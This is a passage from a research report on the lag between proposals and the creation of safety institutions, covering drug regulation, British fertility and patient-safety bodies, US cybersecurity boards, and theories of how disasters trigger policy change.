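Thalidomide gave little reason for much of what Congress passed. The drug worked well as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it, and the existing safety review had kept it off the American market. Congress required proof of effectiveness because that was in the bill when the public started paying attention. Other parts of the law did respond to the scandal. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, where previously it had only to not object, and doctors generally had to get patients' consent before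 giving them experimental drugs. The effort had started with Kefauver's proposed limits on patents, which Congress left out of the law.

The requirement to prove a drug's effectiveness arrived 1.5 years after Kefauver's bill. The interval would be 2.8 years if counted from the hearings, but this report counts from the bill because the hearings were not a proposal. The law gave drugs approved since 1938 a two-year grace period, and the FDA's review of them began in 1966 and ran into the 1980s.

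These are three separate lags rather than one 83-year wait for the FDA, because nobody in 1879 was asking for proof of effectiveness. The lags shortened from 28 years to 5 and then to 1.5. Each later law extended an agency that already had inspectors, lawyers and supporters in Congress. For a technology that has no regulator yet, the 28-year lag is the closer comparison, although Congress today is far more used to regulating products than it was in 1879.

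### Britain's voluntary drug committee

Britain had no official check on the safety of most new drugs when the whisky company Distillers began selling thalidomide there in 1958. Distillers withdrew it in late 1961. An expert panel then advised ministers to set up a body to examine new drugs, and in June 1963 they appointed the Committee on Safety of Drugs. The committee began work on 1 January 1964, about a year after the panel's advice and two years after the withdrawal.

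The committee had no legal powers. The drug companies' trade associations promised that their members would not test or sell a new drug without its approval, and the arrangement worked for years. The companies had good reason to cooperate, because the National Health Service (NHS) paid for most prescriptions and they had just seen what thalidomide did to Distillers. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in September 1971, almost ten years after thalidomide's withdrawal. Congress had needed eleven months because it already had an agency and a pending bill.

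### A fertility regulator without a disaster

In July 1978 Lesley Brown, an Englishwoman, gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. No British law covered IVF or research on spare embryos, and in 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider both. In its July 1984 report, the committee recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

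In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research altogether. The bill ran out of time, but it frightened scientists. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and published guidelines. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that it was waiting for a law.

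The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took up its licensing powers on 1 August 1991, 7.0 years after Warnock's report and 13 years after the first IVF birth. The voluntary authority does not count as the HFEA's first operation because it was a private scheme that clinics could ignore. For the same reason, the insurers' aircraft inspections of 1921 did not count as a federal regulator.

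Fear of a ban seems to have created some of the pressure for regulation that disasters created elsewhere. An industry facing regulation can usually wait, but embryo researchers could have had their work banned if Powell's bill had come back, so they wanted a strict regulator soon. This may also explain why their voluntary scheme led to a law, while the American accountants' scheme helped delay one for over twenty years. Even so, the HFEA took almost as long to arrive as the European Chemicals Agency.

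### England's investigator of medical accidents

In March 2015 a House of Commons committee recommended an independent body that would investigate serious accidents in the NHS the way investigators examine air crashes. Two academics, Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent, had argued for something similar in a medical journal a few months earlier, and a strict count would start from their article, making the lag almost half a year longer. No single accident prompted the proposal, though official inquiries had recently detailed avoidable deaths at hospitals in Stafford and Morecambe Bay.

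Ministers put the investigators inside an existing NHS organisation by an order of April 2016, so they did not need a new law. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in April 2017, 2.0 years after the committee's report.

Without a law of its own, though, HSIB could not guarantee that what witnesses told its investigators would stay confidential. A parliamentary committee called for legislation in April 2016, according to a speaker in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021). The government introduced a bill in 2019, but it lapsed when ministers called a general election. The Health and Care Act passed in April 2022. In October 2023, 8.5 years after the first proposal, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB, with powers to enter premises and demand documents, and with legal protection for what witnesses say.

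In Britain, drug safety, fertility treatment and medical accidents each had a body without statutory powers working on them within about two years of the official proposal. Statutory powers followed six to eight years after that body started work. Three cases from one country are limited evidence, but they suggest that forecasters should estimate separately when a British body will open and when it will gain statutory powers.

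HSSIB almost lost its independence less than three years after it was set up. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and prosecutes hospitals and other care providers. The government accepted the recommendation and included the merger in its Health Bill of May 2026. In a fact sheet published that month, *Health Bill* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care said the merger would reduce duplication and that recommendations would get more attention if they came from the regulator. The department planned to delay the merger until the CQC, which had problems of its own, had improved.

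Critics feared that even if the law kept the investigators' files closed, staff might not speak openly to an organisation that could prosecute their employer, just as pilots would not report to the FAA. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports that the CQC instead worried that its investigators might learn of a danger to patients and not be allowed to tell its inspectors, who could act on it. One amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, would have put the investigators under a committee with most of its members from outside the CQC.

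The government dropped the merger in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed on 22 October that its proposals now preserved HSSIB's current status. The bill was still before the House of Lords later that month, but HSSIB already exists under the 2022 Act and does not need the bill to pass. Ministers had similarly planned in 2010 to break up the HFEA and give much of its work to the CQC, but they dropped that plan in January 2013.

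### The American board that does not exist

*To Err Is Human* (2000), a National Academies report first released in November 1999, estimated that errors in hospitals killed at least 44,000 Americans a year. It recommended a Center for Patient Safety inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, and a nationwide system for compulsory reporting of serious harm. People often trace the idea of an American patient-safety board to this report, but it did not propose an investigation board. Measuring the wait for a board from 1999 would therefore exaggerate it.

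AHRQ did set up a patient-safety programme, but cuts have weakened it. By July 2026 the agency had 74 employees, down from about 300 in early 2025, and it was halting at least 104 grants, many of them for patient safety, according to AJMC (2026). Congress never created the compulsory reporting system. Instead, a 2005 law let hospitals report voluntarily and in confidence to private research groups, but in 2018 about 40% of the hospitals that Medicare pays were not doing so.

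KFF Health News' *Will a ‘National Patient Safety Board,’ Modeled After the NTSB, Actually Fly?* describes a 2014 campaign for a national board that never produced a bill. A new coalition, led by a Pittsburgh health organisation, formed in early 2021. Representative Nanette Barragán of California introduced the first bill on 1 December 2022, and LegiScan's *National Patient Safety Board Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as dead. A presidential advisory council considered creating a board by executive order, but its September 2023 report recommended a White House coordinator and a team of experts instead. Barragán introduced a second bill on 8 March 2024 with Michael Burgess, a Republican and a doctor, but it also went to committee and expired with the Congress.

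No such board existed in December 2026, so the case is censored. The lag is at least 4.0 years if counted from Barragán's first bill, or about 12 if counted from the 2014 campaign. The bill is the safer starting point because it certainly meets the definition of a first serious proposal.

England moved faster partly because its government runs most hospitals. A minister could order the creation of an investigation branch, and the NHS could hardly lobby against its own minister. An American board with its own powers needs an act of Congress. Karen Wolk Feinstein, who leads the coalition, told a forum in 2023 that legislators always ask first what their local health systems think. Health care is the dominant employer in at least 47 states, and hospitals, nursing homes and medical professionals spent $220 million on lobbying Congress in 2022.

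The coalition responded by proposing a weaker board. Under the 2022 bill, the board would have needed a health-care organisation's permission to investigate, and could not have named any provider in its reports. The National Transportation Safety Board, on which the proposal was originally modelled, can demand evidence and does name companies. Feinstein argued that hospitals would hide bad events if the public could see them. Some patients' groups were unhappy with the bill because they thought secrecy had already failed under the 2005 law. The concessions therefore lost the board some of its natural supporters without winning over the hospitals, whose main association would not give KFF Health News an opinion on the proposal.

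The lack of a triggering event probably matters as much as the lobbying. Medical errors kill far more Americans than air crashes do, but usually one at a time and in private, and court settlements sometimes forbid families to discuss the deaths. England had public inquiries that named hospitals and described what happened there. An American inquiry of that kind might do more for the bill than another estimate of the national death toll.

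The first three rows of the table are grants of power to an existing agency, not new bodies.

| Institution or power | First serious proposal | Trigger | Legal creation | First operation | Full powers | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control of food and drugs on sale | 1879 | February 1906 | June 1906 | January 1907 | January 1907 | About 28 |
| US safety review before sale | June 1933 (November 1937 for the review itself) | Autumn 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 | June 1938 | 5.0 (0.6 for the review itself) |
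| US proof of effectiveness | April 1961 | July 1962 | October 1962 | October 1962 | 1980s for older drugs | 1.5 |
| Committee on Safety of Drugs (UK) | 1962–63 | Late 1961 | June 1963 (no statute) | January 1964 | September 1971 (under the Medicines Act) | About 1 |
| HFEA (UK) | July 1984 | None | November 1990 | August 1991 | August 1991 | 7.0 |
| HSIB, later HSSIB (England) | March 2015 | None clear | April 2016 (order) | April 2017 | October 2023 | 2.0 |
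| National Patient Safety Board (US) | December 2022 (2014 if the campaign counts) | None | Not created | None | None | At least 4.0 (about 12 from the campaign) |

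## Cybersecurity: emergency response teams and incident review

Computer break-ins, like medical errors, mostly happen out of sight, and victims often prefer to keep quiet about them. Even so, the United States had a team to help victims less than six weeks after the first big attack on the Internet, in 1988. A board to find out why such attacks succeed began work only in 2022, although its supporters trace the idea to 1991. The government dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

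### A response team in five weeks

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of those then on the Internet. The Internet was still mainly a research network, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had paid for much of it.

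DARPA official William Scherlis wrote to the agency's head to propose a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). On 14 November 1988, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and they agreed to start the team there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December, though one copy of its press release (DARPA, 1988) is dated 13 December. Researchers on the network could report attacks to the team's coordination center, now known as CERT/CC, and get expert help.

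DARPA could move this fast because it had money and a contractor. The Defense Department had founded the institute in 1984 and still supported it, so DARPA needed no new law or budget. Officials who reviewed the worm wanted a national centre under the National Security Agency's (NSA) National Computer Security Center and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). DARPA started its own prototype without waiting for those two agencies, and left them to coordinate similar teams elsewhere. By 1991 the NSA had shrunk its Computer Security Center to a small office and NIST was short of money and technical staff, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). A national centre that depended on them would probably have taken longer.

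The team had no power over anyone, and the people who called it wanted its help. It is therefore a good guide to how quickly an agency can start a service for its own users, but a poor guide to how quickly a government can set up a regulator.

This case is also hard to code. Scherlis's memo was internal, so it doesn't meet the definition of a first serious proposal, and the earliest published proposal may be the announcement that the team existed. Using the memo anyway gives a lag of about 0.1 years. A strict coder would record a lag of zero or leave the case out. Leaving out such cases would make institutions look slower than they are.

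### What the 1991 committee wanted

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote *Computers at Risk*. One of its recommendations was a "repository of incident data", a database of break-ins, failures and threats. Researchers would use it, and security staff could show it to managers who were reluctant to spend money on protection. The committee mentioned the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) only as one possible model for collecting the data, along with the tracking that CERT had begun and NIST was planning.

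The committee proposed an Information Security Foundation, which would be a private, non-profit organisation chartered by Congress rather than a government investigator. It would write security principles, test products and track incidents, and would be funded mainly by subscriptions and fees from the companies whose products it tested. The committee wanted it outside government partly because federal salary limits made it hard to hire skilled computer specialists.

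*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the committee's plan for a repository the first recorded proposal for something like an NTSB for computers. That reading is generous, because an NTSB sends investigators to reconstruct one accident, while a repository collects basic facts about many. Knake and colleagues note that public lists of software flaws now do part of what the committee wanted. Congress never chartered the Foundation.

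### Thirty years of proposals

The security specialist Richard Bejtlich developed the idea of a "National Digital Security Board" in a blog post in August 2006. In 2012, Neil Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, made a similar case. So did Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, in a professional journal article whose title included the name "Major Cyberincident Investigations Board".

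The first developed plan came from a workshop that the National Science Foundation sponsored in February 2014. Two pages of its report, published that July, set out next steps, possible pitfalls and several ways to organise the work. Between 2015 and 2019 other writers recommended a board in the trade press, a law review and the *Wall Street Journal*. Rob Knake, a former White House official, suggested attaching one to a federal insurance scheme and later testified to Congress about it.

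In December 2020 a security company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a firm whose software many government agencies used to manage their networks. US officials later blamed Russian intelligence. Within days of the discovery, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called for a "Cyber NTSB" in the *Washington Post*. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia raised the idea at a hearing in February 2021, and congressional staff began drafting bills. Before Congress acted, President Biden established a Cyber Safety Review Board in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) through Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021.

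Knake and colleagues were holding a series of workshops on how to design such a board when Biden signed the order. They had planned to draw up a research agenda, but used the last sessions to discuss how DHS should carry out the order.

### Why earlier breaches produced no board

Several large breaches came before SolarWinds. Thieves took the details of some 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in 2013. In 2015 the government found that hackers had copied records on 21.5 million people from its own personnel office, and in 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax lost data on about 147 million Americans. None of these breaches led to the creation of a board, although the 2014 plan was already available when the last two were discovered.

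Bellovin and Adam Shostack, a security consultant, examined this puzzle in a submission to a presidential commission. Shostack (2016) reports in *Why Don't We Have an Incident Repository?* that they found plenty of folklore about the reasons but no rigorous answer, and recommended that someone study the question. Several explanations are plausible.

A breach seldom kills anyone and leaves no crash site, so a review board would first have to find out that an attack had happened. Knake and colleagues write that security professionals widely believe companies avoid reporting attacks even where the law requires it. When a company does investigate, it often hires the investigators through a law firm so it can keep their findings out of court. The investigators then have little reason to look deeply into the company's mistakes and even less to publish them.

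Some senior people in the industry also thought a board was unnecessary because they believed they already knew why attacks succeeded, namely that victims had neglected basic precautions such as installing updates. But at one of the Harvard sessions, a participant presented a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches. Another participant, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of them, replied that the paper had that case wrong. The true facts were not public. If researchers can publish a mistaken account of a famous breach that no one is free to correct, the industry understands the causes of attacks less well than it believes.

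Congress had a further reason to wait because others were already investigating breaches. Police, regulators and insurers all did so, and House committees wrote long reports on the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management and Equifax. Opponents of the Chemical Safety Board had likewise said that existing agencies could do its job.

These explanations account for the long delay but not for why it ended, since SolarWinds killed nobody and its victims feared lawsuits too. One difference was that the hackers had reached at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies through the same supplier, so no single victim could reconstruct the whole attack. Another was that a new president took office five weeks after the discovery, and his staff were soon writing a cybersecurity order that could easily include a board. The personnel-office breach had embarrassed the government at least as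 much, so the timing probably mattered more than the scale of the attack.

The order also avoided a fight with companies, because it gave the board no power to make them cooperate.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board at work

DHS launched the board in February 2022. It had appointed 15 of a possible 20 members, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*. Biden had ordered the board to begin by reviewing SolarWinds, the attack that led to its creation, but DHS instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, free software used in many other programs. The board never published a review of the SolarWinds attack.

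The board, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called an advisory body, differed from the NTSB in three ways. It had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse to hand over documents. It was not independent, since a DHS official chaired it and it reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its members were officials and company executives with other full-time jobs, supported by staff from CISA, which is part of DHS.

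The part-time members also had conflicts of interest. The NSA had a seat (CISA, 2024), although the board's job included reviewing how government agencies had responded to attacks. The deputy chair worked for Google and stood aside when the board reviewed Microsoft, a Google rival.

Knake and colleagues predicted in November 2021 that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully unless the law made them. They thought the board might learn something about SolarWinds because the attack was famous, but that reviews of other incidents would be nearly impossible. They were partly wrong, as the board finished three reviews in under three years. In July 2022 it warned that vulnerable copies of Log4j might remain in use for a decade or more. In August 2023 it described how a loose group that included teenagers had broken into large companies, often by tricking phone companies or employees.

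The third review, published in April 2024, was the most important. Chinese hackers had read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary, through Microsoft's online service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. A month later, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The review was not the only reason for Microsoft's changes, since the company had begun a security overhaul in November 2023. Still, it shows that a board without subpoena power can sometimes investigate and bluntly criticize one of the government's largest suppliers. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but it had federal customers to reassure, and a company with less to lose from refusing might have told the board nothing.

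In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

### Dismissal, and proposals for a replacement

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the board's. In his memo, he wrote of eliminating "the misuse of resources", according to Communications of the ACM's *Trump Administration Dismisses Members of All DHS Advisory Panels, including CSRB*. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members*, Bellovin (2025) called the decision dangerous and purely political.

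The board had just begun to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, when its members were dismissed. One dismissed member said the board had taken a few years to work out how to investigate, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). A former member expected any successors to have to restart the Salt Typhoon review.

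The Trump administration did not formally abolish the board. DHS's nominee for deputy secretary told senators in February 2025 that the department would reconstitute it "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, Sen. Mark Warner and three other Democratic senators asked for its return, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). As of early December 2026, DHS had announced no new appointments, so the board apparently still had no members.

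By then, members of Congress were proposing other boards. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and the board would have technical staff and could subpoena witnesses. These provisions address the old board's main weaknesses, but the new board would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents, so it would not fully replace the old one. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

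A statute would give a new board some protection, as one has given the Chemical Safety Board, but a president could still leave its seats empty.

### Seven years, nine or thirty-one

The Cyber Safety Review Board took about 31 years to arrive if counted from 1991, or 7.6 years if counted from the July 2014 plan. The difference between these figures is larger than most of the lags in aviation or medicine, and the choice of start date depends entirely on what the coder thinks the 1991 committee proposed.

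The year 1991 is hard to defend as the date an investigation board was first proposed, because the committee wanted a database and a private foundation. Compulsory reporting of attacks is a closer match for the database. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman proposed in 2021 that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, report attacks within 72 hours to a new CISA office that would analyse them, according to PubKGroup's *Senate Committee Releases Cyber Incident Reporting Bill*. Congress passed a reporting law in March 2022, but CISA had still not issued the final rule in late 2025. The 31-year figure is better evidence of how long experts had complained about the lack of data.

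The 2014 date is probably a little late, because Bellovin's article of November 2012 had already named a body and its function. Bejtlich's blog post was earlier, but a practitioner's blog post doesn't qualify. Counting from Bellovin's article gives a lag of 9.2 years: 8.1 before the SolarWinds hack was discovered, 0.4 between the discovery and Biden's order, and 0.7 between the order and the launch. For a coder who thinks a journal column is too slight to count, the lag is 7.6 years, measured from the 2014 date.

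Both figures assume that the board counts as a safety institution. It qualifies because it was meant to be permanent and published real investigations, but only marginally, since it had no full-time members and depended on borrowed staff. If subpoena power is required, the board that Knake and colleagues recommended in November 2021 has not yet been created, and its lag is censored at a minimum of 5.1 years.

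CERT arrived sooner than the review board partly because a company under attack wants a response team, while an inquiry into its mistakes mostly helps other companies. Aviation's near-miss reporting system met the same reluctance and took about as long to arrive as the board.

### Agencies that advise, and a bureau that does not exist

The European Commission proposed a European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA) in February 2003. The EU adopted the founding regulation in March 2004, and the agency was fully working by September 2005, 2.6 years after the proposal. The European Chemicals Agency, which the Commission also proposed, took 7.3 years. Counting from January 2002, when governments supported a "cyber-security task force", would add a year to ENISA's lag.

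ENISA could advise governments and help them cooperate, but it could not order companies to do anything, so it imposed no costs for industry to oppose. Britain challenged ENISA's legal basis in the European Court of Justice but lost in 2006, after the agency had opened. The EU first gave the agency a temporary mandate, then kept extending it until making the agency permanent in 2019.

CISA, which supplied the review board's staff, was mostly a reorganisation of an existing DHS directorate. The directorate protected federal networks and advised the owners of power stations and other infrastructure, and DHS wanted to turn it into an agency with a clearer name and more standing. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House homeland security committee, introduced a bill for this in June 2016. Congress passed a later version, and Trump signed it on 16 November 2018. The lag was 2.4 years, even though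 the department had asked for the change. The agency could start work at once because it already had its staff. By September 2026 it had lost around 1,000 workers, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and experts set up by Congress, recommended creating a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau would collect data on attacks from insurers and from companies that clean up after breaches, so that the government could measure which defences work. Senator Angus King, the commission's co-chairman, tried to add a bureau within the Department of Commerce to a defence bill (PubKGroup, *Lawmakers Push Cyber Updates in Senate Defense Bill*), but the provision did not become law. In October 2025 the commission's successor, CSC 2.0, reported that Congress had still not created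 the bureau and was unlikely to do so soon (*2025 Annual Report on Implementation*).

The same commission recommended a cyber bureau in the State Department, which opened in April 2022, only 2.1 years later. The department could set up that office by itself and needed nothing from private companies to run it. A statistics bureau needs data that companies would rather keep private, and R Street Institute's *Bureau of Cyber Statistics* argues that Congress should create it by law. No breach has made the lack of statistics urgent. Even SolarWinds, nine months after the recommendation, led to an investigation board rather than a statistics bureau.

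CERT, ENISA, CISA and the review board could use all the powers in their founding texts as soon as they opened, so each body's date of first operation is also its date of full powers.

| Institution | First serious proposal | Trigger | Legal creation | First operation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | November 1988 (internal memo) | November 1988 | December 1988 (agency decision) | December 1988 | 0.1 |
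| ENISA | February 2003 | None | March 2004 | September 2005 | 2.6 |
| CISA | June 2016 | None clear | November 2018 | November 2018 | 2.4 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | November 2012 | December 2020 | May 2021 (order) | February 2022; members dismissed January 2025 | 9.2 (7.6 from the 2014 plan; about 31 from 1991) |
| US cyber investigation board with subpoena power | November 2021 | None | Not created | None | At least 5.1 |
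| Bureau of Cyber Statistics | March 2020 | None | Not created by October 2025 | None | At least 5.6 (6.7 if still absent in December 2026) |

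## What triggers creation

The Cyber Safety Review Board opened 14 months after the SolarWinds hack, following eight years in which similar proposals had failed. Many other safety institutions also came after a long period of inaction, a shock and then a quick decision. Including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the five sectors have 26 institutions or grants of power that became operational, and 16 of these followed an identifiable trigger. In ten of the 16, more than half of the lag came before the trigger. But historians find triggers by looking back from an institution that exists, so these cases are much less useful for predicting what will follow the next disaster.

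### Before and after the trigger

| Institution or power | Trigger | Years from proposal to trigger | Years from trigger to creation | Years from creation to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautics Branch | Airship crash, 1925 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Air Safety Board | Senator's death in a crash, 1935 | None | 3.1 | Under 1 |
| Federal Aviation Agency | Mid-air collision, 1958 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
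| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Airliner crash, 1974 | 8–9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| IAEA | Soviet bomb test, 1953 | 7.4 | 4.0 | About 5 |
| Federal Reserve | Bank panic, 1907 | None | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| FDIC | Bank closures, 1933 | 47.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SEC | Bank closures and Senate hearings, 1933 | About 14 | About 1.3 | 0.3 |
| PCAOB | Enron's collapse, 2001 | 23.5 | 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| CFPB | Financial crisis, 2008 | About 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
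| US control of food and drugs | *The Jungle*, 1906 | About 27 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| US drug safety review | Elixir poisonings, 1937 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| US proof that drugs work | Thalidomide story, 1962 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Committee on Safety of Drugs (UK) | Thalidomide's withdrawal, 1961 | None | About 1.5 | About 0.5 |
| CERT/CC | Internet worm, 1988 | None | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | SolarWinds hack, 2020 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

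Governments created ten of the 16 bodies less than a year after the trigger, and the median for all 16 was about eight months. The median time from trigger to first operation was 1.3 years, and 13 of the 16 were working within three years.

The three exceptions had different problems. The Federal Reserve had no agreed plan, the IAEA needed a treaty between hostile powers, and the Air Safety Board had to wait for a law reorganising all airline regulation. The Chemical Safety Board isn't in the table because no single accident clearly led to it. It breaks the pattern in another way, since its longest wait came after the law creating it had passed.

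The gaps are short partly because the definition of a trigger tends to exclude events followed by years of argument. Dating the SEC's trigger to the stock market crash of October 1929 would lengthen its second interval from about 1.3 years to 4.6. Dating the IAEA's trigger to the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, would nearly double its second interval.

The ten institutions without a trigger had a median lag of about five years, against about seven for those with one. Five of the ten opened within three years of being proposed, and in each case governments already wanted the body and faced little opposition, so the shorter median doesn't mean that disasters slow governments down. Proposals without such backing need a shock, and some never get one. The National Patient Safety Board and the Bureau of Cyber Statistics had neither strong backing nor a trigger, and neither has been created.

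### Kinds of trigger

Eight of the 16 triggers were sudden disasters, including the two computer attacks. Four were financial crises. Three were scandals or exposés: *The Jungle*, the thalidomide story and Enron. The remaining one, the Soviet bomb test, led to a treaty bargain.

Five of the ten institutions without a trigger began with an executive decision by a president, a department or the European Commission: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cybersecurity agencies CISA and ENISA, the European Chemicals Agency and the Toxic Substances Control Act. Official reports led to Britain's fertility regulator and England's investigator of medical accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the chemical weapons inspectorate came out of treaty bargains. The Chemical Safety Board comes closest to imitation, since its designers copied the NTSB.

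These categories overlap. The Aeronautics Branch followed a crash, a public scandal over Billy Mitchell's accusations and a report by the Morrow board. It might have come later if any one of these had not happened. But a disaster or scandal makes politicians want to act, while a commission gives them proposals to enact. Parliament took more than six years to pass a law after Warnock's report on fertility treatment, which did not follow a disaster.

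Copying a famous institution also seems to provide a design but little urgency, and the wait can still be long. Crash investigators inspired proposals for boards covering chemicals, English hospitals, cyberattacks and American hospitals. The chemicals board took at least 9.9 years to open, the English hospitals board at least 2.0 years and the cyberattacks board at least 9.2 years. The American hospitals board has not opened.

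The three exposés led to laws within nine months, but two of them appeared when Congress was already considering a bill. Financial crises led to both the quick law for the FDIC and the slow one for the Federal Reserve. The kind of trigger is therefore a poor guide to speed unless one also knows how far the proposal had progressed.

### Three theories of sudden change

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), offered an explanation of why readiness matters. He described three streams that run largely independently: pressing problems, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics (elections, public mood and organised interests). A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets somebody join the three. The people who do this, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, spend years promoting a solution and waiting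 for a problem to attach it to.

Kingdon's account predicts that a crisis without a worked-out proposal will produce little at first, as in 1907, and that the resulting law may fit its crisis badly. For example, thalidomide led to the passage of Kefauver's requirement that drugs be shown to work, although thalidomide did work. The account also allows for opportunities that arise without a disaster, such as the arrival of a new president. Its weakness is that anyone can say after a failure that the politics were not ready. Using it to forecast would require measuring political readiness before the crisis.

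Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* treats earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. In his model, the attention a disaster gets depends on the damage and deaths, the area affected, media coverage, the number of groups that mobilise to discuss it, and those groups' attitudes to existing policy. Under this model, two equally destructive events will have different results if only one has organised people ready to explain it.

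*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, sets out a theory called punctuated equilibrium. In this theory, a small group of officials and interested firms controls a policy for years and keeps changes small. Then the public comes to see the subject differently, opponents take it to another committee, court or level of government, and policy changes abruptly. Deposit insurance fits this pattern well, since it began as a dispute among bankers and became an issue for voters. The theory also predicts that major changes will cluster, and Congress did create the FDIC and the SEC within a year of each other. It gives a reason to doubt smooth projections, but it is less useful for estimating when an institution will be created because it doesn't predict when the next burst of change will come.

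Birkland's theory is the easiest of the three to check, because it predicts which disasters should matter. He compared earthquakes with hurricanes and found that the model fitted earthquakes better, according to lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare. When witnesses before Congress discussed earthquakes in general, their most common subject was the federal programme to reduce earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes mostly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. A community of engineers and scientists wanted an earthquake policy and could use each new earthquake to argue for it.

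Even so, the earthquake programme was slow to arrive. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, links the 1977 law that set it up to the earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and at San Fernando, California, in 1971. Congress passed a flood insurance law in 1956, but the programme never started because the House refused to fund it, and a working one had to wait for another law in 1968. Relief was easier to fund than prevention. From 1988 to mid-1996, one of the main federal funds for reducing future damage received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Politicians quickly get credit for helping victims, but few people notice when a flood does no harm.

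### Do disasters change votes or policies?

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters make individual legislators more likely to support environmental bills. He collected 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen came soon after one of five shocks: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, the Bhopal gas leak, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He compared members' votes on those fifteen with the same members' votes on other environmental bills in the same year.

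Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on the disaster bills. Kahn attributes this to the bills being more ambitious. The average sponsor of a disaster bill had voted with environmentalists about 73% of the time, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. If he is right, a disaster encourages advocates to ask for more than the average member will accept. Members were also slightly more likely to miss these votes.

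The test may understate the effect of disasters, because Kahn took his votes from a campaign group's list that mostly left out uncontroversial ones. For example, the list omitted a House vote after Three Mile Island, passed by 350 to 10, to give the nuclear regulator another $5 million to train inspectors. This is the kind of modest measure one would expect a disaster to produce.

Kahn also measured how quickly attention faded. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979–80 and three times in 1987–88. *New York Times* coverage of the disasters he tracked fell to nothing within three years. Together with the speed of the successful cases, this suggests that a proposal that has not been adopted three years after a disaster will probably need another disaster to succeed.

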